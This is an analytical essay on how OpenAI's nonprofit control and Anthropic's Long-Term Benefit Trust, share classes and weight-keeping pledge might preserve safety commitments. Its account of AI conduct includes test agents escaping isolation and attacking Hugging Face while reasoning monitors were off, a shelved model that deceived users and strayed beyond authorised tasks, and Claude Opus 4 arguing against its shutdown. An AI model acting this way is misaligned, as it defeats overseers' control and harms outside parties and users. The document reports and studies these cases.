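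Burnham's central principle is that humans must "always" retain control of AI, a promise as open-ended as a cemetery's perpetual care. The proposed compact so far has no term, review date or budget, and no body to take over if the first arrangement fails. The partners behind the Svalbard seed vault at least agreed on their roles for ten years. Negotiators have about a year to add such terms before another country takes over the G20 presidency and can leave the compact off the agenda, much as the Knesset left Shoham's post empty.

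## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control of a company

The Manchester Compact would rely on AI companies agreeing to outside checks. OpenAI has had a body with the legal power to overrule it since 2019, because the nonprofit that set up the company kept control of it. The nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023 the nonprofit's board fired the company's chief executive, but he was reinstated within a week. A year later OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control over the company.

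### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with no products and no investors to pressure its board. OpenAI (2024) reports $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Elon Musk. The founders expected progress to come mainly from researchers' ideas, but the best systems needed more and more computing power. By 2019 they thought building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than 70 times what donors had given in cash.

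The nonprofit therefore created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. OpenAI (2019) capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. This relaxed the rule that Hansmann thought made nonprofits trustworthy, since insiders could now share in the profits up to a limit.

The nonprofit's board still had final authority. Investors and employees signed agreements that stated, in large purple boxes, that OpenAI's charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

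### The board fires Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

*Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of the University of Chicago business school's podcast Capitalisn't, concludes that the board was "toothless", though it had the legal power to remove Altman. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The board couldn't, however, make hundreds of engineers work for somebody else, much as California's cemetery bureau can revoke a licence but can't make anyone cut the grass. Many employees also had money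 at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors. The directors explained almost nothing about their decision, which gave the staff little reason to side with them.

Even senior people seem to have forgotten whom the board served. Shortly after the firing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer reportedly told director Helen Toner that she had violated her duties by voting for it. As Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out, her duty was to humanity, not to shareholders.

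### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the firing, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this research over the next four years.

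Sutskever was one of the directors who voted to fire Altman. He and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year into the planned four. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20%. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. The remaining researchers moved to other teams, so alignment work continued, but outsiders couldn't tell what share of the computing power it now received.

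The pledge would have caused trouble even if everyone had meant to keep it. It didn't specify whether the team would get its fifth all at once or in yearly instalments. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year, the promised fifth would have shrunk to 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

A bigger weakness was that OpenAI controlled every part of the promise. It owned or rented the chips, decided what counted as alignment research, and could dissolve the team that was supposed to benefit. Nobody outside the company had a right to see the figures.

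### The attorneys general step in

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It would run OpenAI's business, while the nonprofit held shares and paid for charitable work in areas such as health and education.

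The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, stood in the way of the conversion. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all (OpenAI, 2025). It completed the conversion on 28 October 2025.

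| | Who had the last word | Limit on investors | Money OpenAI needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The nonprofit's board | No investors | What donors would give |
| 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Capped returns | About $10 billion |
| 2024 plan, dropped | The company's board | No cap | More than it had "imagined" |
| 2025 | The nonprofit, through its power to appoint the company's board | No cap, but profit may not influence safety decisions | Hundreds of billions, perhaps trillions |

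The attorneys general protected OpenAI's beneficiaries roughly as the Massachusetts court protected Franklin's in 1960, when it stopped a plan that all the insiders supported. But they didn't preserve the profit caps, which would have given the nonprofit most of the gains if OpenAI became extremely valuable.

### Who controls what now

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the time of the conversion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

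The Foundation can appoint every director of the company because it alone holds a special class of shares, called Class N. Without these shares, it could lose any vote, since it owns only 26% of the company. It can also remove directors, though Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, noted in an earlier update that this power isn't exclusive. Someone else may therefore be able to remove a director the Foundation wants to keep, but only the Foundation can choose the replacement.

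The Foundation's strongest tool is its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its papers. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than the law requires of directors of a public benefit corporation.

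### What California can enforce

The most detailed terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the conversion. It has no end date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. Any dispute goes to the San Francisco Superior Court. That already makes it much stronger than the 20% pledge, which no outsider could enforce.

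But the memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply, and the attorney general keeps his ordinary powers over charities. The only parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and OpenAI, so a member of the public who suspects a breach would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act.

The attorney general does at least have a right to information. Senior people at the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, and some of the Foundation's directors must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least annually. The Foundation must also give him 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors. He can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense.

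Twenty-one days is short, given that reviewing the original restructuring took a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The notice period doesn't start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, which gives the state some leeway. But an attorney general who disliked a change would still have to go to court to stop it, because the right to notice doesn't include a veto.

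The memorandum has a larger gap near its beginning. The Foundation controls the company only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The control the memorandum describes could therefore end even if the memorandum stayed in force forever. The memorandum doesn't forbid the board from giving up the shares, though the directors would have to reconcile that decision with their duty to the mission, and the attorney general would presumably get his 21 days' notice.

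The memorandum also depends on who is attorney general. California elects its attorney general every four years, or 25 times in a century, and any winner could agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum. An attorney general with less interest in it could leave it in place but stop asking for meetings.

### Two directors out of eleven

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter was the only exception until 9 September 2026, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The agreements required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the conversion, and Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline.

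OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", which is an understandable concern after the board's clash with the staff nearly destroyed the company in November 2023. But if the Foundation ever needs to overrule the company's directors, nine of the people voting will be those directors, and Kolter and Christiano would need four of them to change sides.

Some of the nine have other ties to the business. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics marking the deal's first anniversary, adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras. Altman also had more than $2 billion in personal stakes across roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

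The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. That seems fair about the boards, but some of its other criticisms are weaker. It counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years, but at least two, including Superalignment, were dissolved before OpenAI signed the memorandum. It also accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission, whereas Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, found the mission unchanged. The two may be relying on different documents, since a charity can change its summary of its mission without changing its legal purpose.

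In September 2026 Not For Private Gain went through the agreements point by point. Its ratings of the 20 commitments break down like this:

| Rating | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Partly met, uncertain or not yet due | 4 |

"Presumed" is the largest group because so little is public. For instance, OpenAI hasn't published the contract that is supposed to give the safety committee its right of approval, so the coalition could only assume that the right exists. The attorneys general may know much more, but the public they act for can't tell whether they do.

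### The Hugging Face incident

The arrangement's hardest test so far came in the summer of 2026. During security tests, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. The incident, as described in Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, has much in common with the Karolinska freezer failure.

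OpenAI's staff noticed messages passing between agents as early as May but didn't understand their significance. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The automated monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, by which time Hugging Face had already disclosed it.

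It isn't publicly known whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. A committee like that can refuse to approve a finished model, but it's badly placed to notice a problem in the middle of a test.

None of this is unique to nonprofit control. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though less seriously. In OpenAI's case, California's attorney general did respond, announcing an investigation in September.

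### Delayed releases

There is also evidence that OpenAI can still delay or pause its work. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Its requests for more information had delayed others, and he recalled no pushback from the company. In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing as a model called Astra approached a critical level of hacking ability.

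The clearest case came a month later, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception than before and trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

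The company gave up a planned launch in a competitive market, which took real restraint, more than the history of the 20% pledge would suggest. But the decision didn't cost it much, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the shelved model's planned date. A model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so an ordinary company might have made the same choice. And Jain works for the company, so its safety staff may have influenced the decision more than the Foundation did. The harder test would come if the committee wanted a popular model that earns billions withdrawn for a year.

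### The case that money strengthens the mission

OpenAI argues that the conversion made the nonprofit stronger. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, wrote that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more good it can do. He announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI's risks.

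The figures support his view. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. The New York Times reported these figures from a tax filing in December 2026, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of the total was in shares and $26.8 billion was in rights to more shares. Grants rose from $7.6 million in 2024 to about $41 million in 2025. The Foundation then approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

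A better argument than the one about grants is that a nonprofit controlling a laboratory too poor to buy chips would have had little influence over how AGI turned out. If OpenAI did need hundreds of billions of dollars, refusing investors' terms would have preserved its mission but made it irrelevant. That argument justifies raising the money, but it doesn't settle how much the nonprofit should have given up to get it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. At the valuation used in October 2025, half would have been worth $250 billion, or $120 billion more than the nonprofit received.

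The Foundation's spending is still small for its size. A 4% return on $167 billion would be $6.7 billion a year. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be over $8 billion here. But the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation still counts as a public charity, so that rule doesn't apply. A new organisation also probably shouldn't try to give away $8 billion in its first year.

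The bigger problem is that almost all of this wealth is in the company the Foundation is supposed to restrain. If halting a model cut the share price by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on paper, many times what it has given away so far. The warrant adds to the pressure because it rewards only enormous growth. The directors can't pocket the Foundation's money, so Hansmann's rule still offers some protection, but they can easily persuade themselves that a richer Foundation does more good. Anthropic's trust avoids this particular conflict because it has no financial stake.

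Taylor's testimony in Musk's lawsuit suggests that the Foundation may already be drifting. Asked about staff for AI safety research, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The nonprofit doesn't run laboratories, but the agreements require it to supervise the company's safety work. It has hired people to make grants but, as far as outsiders can tell, nobody to do this supervision. Boston's managers let Franklin's fund grow for decades while lending to almost nobody, and the Foundation could likewise invest successfully while neglecting its main job.

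### Does the structure matter?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026) examines whether the different legal forms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lead to different behaviour. The report was published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation, while OpenAI and Anthropic have special arrangements to protect a mission. Lévesque concludes that all three put financial interests first whenever these conflict with other goals, because training and running AI costs so much that none of them can do without investors.

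"Any" is too strong, given the delayed releases. Three companies in the same expensive race are also a small sample, and nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved as an ordinary corporation. Its structure clearly mattered in one respect, because the attorneys general had authority to intervene in 2025 only because a charity owned the company that was about to change. They would have had no comparable authority over Google. But Lévesque's main point fits OpenAI's history well. The nonprofit made concessions when the company needed money in 2019 and again in 2025, and its board lost when it defied the staff and investors in 2023.

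OpenAI needs money again, and in June 2026 it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Inside Philanthropy. Lévesque expects a listing to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but also to give campaigners new ways to push back, both as shareholders and by using the disclosures that securities law requires. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would remain in force after the sale. Anyone who buys shares will be able to sue over a misleading prospectus, a more direct remedy than the memorandum gives the people it is meant to protect.

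## Anthropic: a trust that elects the board and a promise to keep model weights

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, ahead of OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and chose a different way to protect its mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of its directors, and no charity owns the company. In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to keep its retired models' weights, the stored numbers an engineer would need to run the models again.

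### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiary

In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so directors have strong reasons to please them. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but that form gives the public no remedy if the directors neglect the public's interests. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this gap mattered more for AI than for most products, because much of the benefit and harm could fall on people who never deal with the company.

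Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, with the right to elect directors. Five trustees control these shares and must use them to make the company balance profit with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme risks, not to run the business. For example, they could choose directors who would reward managers for testing a model carefully instead of releasing it first.

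When Alcor set up its trust for frozen patients, it had to name itself as the beneficiary because the dead couldn't be one. Anthropic avoided that problem with a purpose trust, which Delaware allows to serve a goal instead of particular people. Somebody still has to be able to enforce it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, explains that the company can, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of it for long enough. It doesn't list the public among the enforcers.

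Anthropic picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, so their colleagues have to reconsider them each year. They can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, but the company may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

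The trust gained its power in stages. It would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The delay gave the company time to correct mistakes in an untested design.

The design also had what Anthropic called a "failsafe". A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow as the trust became more powerful. This was a sensible precaution against reckless or incompetent trustees, but it also allowed the people the trust was supposed to restrain to remove the restraint. The size of the majority was therefore crucial, and Anthropic didn't disclose it. Three years later, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, complained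 that the trust agreement was still secret, as was a separate voting agreement that might affect how the trust chooses directors.

### A majority that lasted a few weeks

| Director elected by the trust | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Software executive | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | February 2026 | |
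| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | |

Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave directors elected by the trust four of the seven seats, about a year ahead of the deadline. Kreps resigned the next month, ending the trust's majority after less than seven weeks. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, when Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public.

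The trust lost its board majority because its trustees left a seat vacant, perhaps because they wanted the right person more than a quick replacement. They could have restored the majority at any time by appointing a director. Israel's commissioner for future generations also disappeared through an unfilled vacancy, but the parliament caused that one.

The trustees have also changed quickly. Of the first five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026. One of the others, Paul Christiano, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined, but by October he was no longer a trustee. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, took a seat that month (Kahn, 2026). The other two trustees were Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve,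 and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the fifth seat was vacant.

Five trustees left in about three years. At that rate the trust would replace around 160 people in a century, and each group would choose the next. Outsiders would find it hard to reverse a run of poor choices, because only trustees have the right to appoint new ones.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, describes its share structure as "novel".

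| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | 49.9% of general votes, shared among all Class A holders | Yes |
| F | A holding company of seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors, from a single share | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
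| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

With 50.1% of the vote, the founders decide most shareholder proposals and fill the three board seats that the trust doesn't. Issuing more Class A shares can't dilute their vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, but this wouldn't weaken their control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that a founder could give away 98% and keep the same say over the Class F share.

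*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the seven as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, isn't in the holding company, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

The table leaves out a limit on the trust's power. One of the trust's four seats belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust picks this director, or removes one who has done nothing wrong, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of the employees, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. The committee can contest only this seat, but the trust needs it for a majority, because its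 other three directors are less than half of a seven-member board.

Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Popular AI reports that, according to the October filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Both can be true, because the trustees act through the directors they choose. But if the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they couldn't block it themselves. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the company could release the model before they finished.

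### Who can overrule the trust

The listing reorganised the shareholders' votes, which changed who could use the failsafe. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the trust now takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over safety the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". The commentator Mowshowitz also concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

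The trust's safety depends on which votes count, which these accounts leave unclear. If it is an ordinary general vote, the seven founders hold 50.1% and could dissolve the trust alone. If only Class A shares count, the founders would need allies. They own about a tenth of the company, and since at least a third of its stock has no vote, they would have roughly 15% of the Class A votes. If employees vote separately through their Class E shares, they would have a veto. This may be the right reading, since Tallarita and Mowshowitz both mention the employees.

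According to NPR, the trust can survive as long as one founder refuses to abolish it. That protects it reasonably well against a quarrel or a bad year, but much less against a change of mind that all the founders share. The seven work together, own the same stock and have built their careers on the same strategy, so if one changed their mind, the others would be more likely to do the same.

### What happens as the founders leave

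The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote it. If they have no majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

| Founders still in the holding company | Founders needed to control the 50.1% | Who fills the three general seats |
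|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | The founders |
| 5 | 3 | The founders |
| 3 | 2 | The founders |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | None, as the share has lapsed | Class A shareholders |

Control therefore becomes more concentrated as founders leave, and just before the arrangement ends, two people could outvote every other shareholder. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, the fifth departure would come after about 22 years on average. A founder's share that lasts two decades may be useful while AI is developing fastest, but it can't protect a promise for a century.

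The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. Reuters explains in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* that the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Companies have often used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at once. A hostile buyer of Anthropic could elect at most three of the seven directors while the trust kept its share.

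The founders' departure also affects whether anyone can still abolish the trust. If the rule requires the consent of those seven people, the first death among them would permanently close that route. A bad group of trustees could then stay in power indefinitely, which is an example of lock-in, a situation so stable that later people can't change it. If the rule means whoever is left in the holding company, the founders' veto would shrink to three people and then perhaps vanish. Boston's managers could change Franklin's trust only with the approval of a court that had no stake in the money. Anthropic's trust relies on insiders for that check at first, so it matters a great deal who inherits their role.

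The filing provides for the loss of the Class T share. Even if someone with no duty to the mission came to hold it, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules. KSL reports that the aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This fallback would return the company to the position Anthropic thought inadequate in 2023, when directors were allowed to serve the public but nobody could make them do so.

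### Too weak or too strong

Anthropic defends founder control by saying the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They can ignore investors who want faster growth, since Class A holders generally can't change the outcome of a vote. In a speech at the listing, reported by NPR, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be sure people can safely control each model, and to resist pressure from investors and politicians.

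Mowshowitz reads the filing less generously. He thinks it commits Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but to slowing down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks it plays down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so lawyers allow narrower promises there than an executive can make in a speech. The filing's cautious wording may therefore be a better guide to what the company will do.

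He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership is evidence for this view. In 2023 the trustees included Christiano, who had founded an AI safety research centre. By October 2026 they were a public health executive, a security expert, an economist and a physicist. They could probably recognise a badly run company. It is less clear that they could tell when a competent and confident team had misjudged a model. To do so, they would depend on experts who might work for the company.

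The law professor Kevin Frazier, interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the design "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the five trustees. He also said he hadn't seen a rule that reserves for the board the decision to release a dangerous model. If managers can make that decision alone, the trust's power to elect most of the board lets it influence who the managers are, but not whether they release the model.

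Jesse Fried of Harvard worries about the opposite problem. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let an independent board guard the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they liked, regardless of the cost to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed".

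The failsafe addresses Fried's objection but strengthens Tallarita's. The people who can remove the trust are among those who stand to lose the most from a cautious decision. Each of the seven founders owns stock worth more than $20 billion, and the 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz and Tallarita are right, Anthropic's staff have a formal way to do something similar. A formal process would at least be more orderly, and employees who care about the mission could also use it to defend that mission.

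Anthropic's financial commitments also create pressure that no voting rule can remove. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and an accompanying private share sale, but has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on computing. About $70.7 billion falls due within a year. Several suppliers that bought non-voting shares also have contracts that set out when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A long pause for safety would cut Anthropic's revenue without reducing what it owes.

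The trust hasn't yet faced a public conflict with the founders, so nobody knows how it would behave in one. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it has no shares that would lose value if it restrained the company. Its main weaknesses are that it can only act slowly and that the people it may need to overrule are also the best placed to abolish it.

### The promise to keep the weights

When a company retires an AI model, it normally stops running it to free computers for newer ones. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and every model it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed about later models, but it did not promise to act on them.

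Anthropic gave several reasons for promising to keep model weights. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can learn from old ones. The models might also have interests that matter morally, although the company is unsure. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and replaced, and sometimes behaved badly when it had no acceptable way to object. A model that expects its developer to keep its weights may have less reason to resist being shut down.

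In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardize the process and to give more help to users attached to a model.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, the first model to go through the full process. The following month the company announced that paying subscribers could still use it and developers could ask for access. The model had said it wanted to keep sharing its thoughts, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company didn't promise the same treatment to every retired model.

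### Storage is the cheap part

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but a rough example is enough. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes two bytes to store:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes.

Ordinary cloud storage costs around $25 per terabyte per month, so one copy would cost about $600 a year and three would cost $1,800. By the endowment formula, a $45,000 fund earning a 4% real return would pay for three copies indefinitely, provided that storage doesn't get more expensive. By comparison, Alcor sets aside $115,000 to keep one frozen body.

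| What the money pays for | Cost per year | Fund needed at 4% | Fund needed at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of one model | $600 | $15,000 | $120,000 |
| Three copies of one model | $1,800 | $45,000 | $360,000 |
| Three copies of 100 models | $180,000 | $4.5 million | $36 million |

Even $36 million is about 0.03% of what Anthropic kept from its share sales. The cost of storing data has also fallen for decades, unlike the wages of a gardener or a guard. Anthropic has put shares worth about $75 billion into its Public Benefit Fund, so it could pay for permanent storage many times over. It hasn't announced a separate fund for storage, which is for now an ordinary company expense.

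Keeping a model ready to use costs far more than storing it. All 2 terabytes must fit in the memory of specialised chips, which takes 25 chips at 80 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, one copy costs about $657,000 a year, more than a thousand times as much as storage. This largely explains why the pledge to keep weights covers every released model, while continued access has so far depended on the model.

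### Copies protect against loss and help thieves

Keeping duplicates elsewhere, as gene banks do, is riskier for model weights than for seeds, because each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal a model that could do harm. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could run the model without Anthropic's monitoring, train away its refusals to help with crimes, or sell it. A model that can help somebody attack a power grid can still do so after its successor comes out, even though old models become less dangerous relative to the best new ones.

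Encryption helps, since Anthropic could store encrypted copies in many places and guard only the key. But losing the key would make every copy unreadable. A standard solution is to split the key among several holders so that any two or three of them can rebuild it. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of failing each year, independently of the others, and nobody replaces a holder who drops out.

| Who holds the key | Chance that it survives 100 years | Holders a thief must rob or bribe |
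|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 37% | 1 |
| Five custodians, any two can rebuild it | 60% | 2 |
| Five custodians, any three can rebuild it | 26% | 3 |

Requiring three holders instead of two makes theft harder but cuts the chance of recovery by more than half. The best way to improve both is to replace failed holders quickly, which makes the security of the weights depend on succession again.

### A file that nobody can run

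To run a retired model, an engineer needs more than its weights. They also need the program that describes how its parts fit together, the scheme that turns text into numbers, and either chips that can do the calculations or a program that imitates those chips. The staff who understood the details will have left within a few years. Similarly, the IT company could afford to store its research tapes but forgot what was on them.

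A computer can easily check the files by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each copy with the original's, which reveals even a single changed digit. But a perfect file can still be useless if the software needed to run the model is gone. A better test would be to run the model every few years, ask it the same questions and compare its answers with the ones on record, much as gene banks thaw a few seeds to see whether they germinate. Anthropic hasn't publicly committed to such a test or to an outside auditor, so if somebody deleted a retired model by mistake, the public might not find out for decades.

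### When the company ends

Anthropic promises to keep the weights for at least the company's lifetime. The promise could therefore end just when another custodian is most needed, and the weights might disappear even if Anthropic had kept its word.

In a bankruptcy, creditors would probably want to sell the weights. A buyer could delete a retired model to save trouble, or keep the file as a trade secret. It is also unclear whether the "lifetime" of Anthropic would end if it merged into another firm. The pledge is a public statement that the models can't sue to enforce, and no outside organisation has an obvious right to sue for them.

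The Long-Term Benefit Trust might help a little. Loops found that Anthropic has to warn the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, and the trust's directors could then try to block the sale. However, an old model might not be capable enough to require a warning. The trust also exists to serve humanity, so its trustees might reasonably approve a sale that benefited the public even if it harmed the archive.

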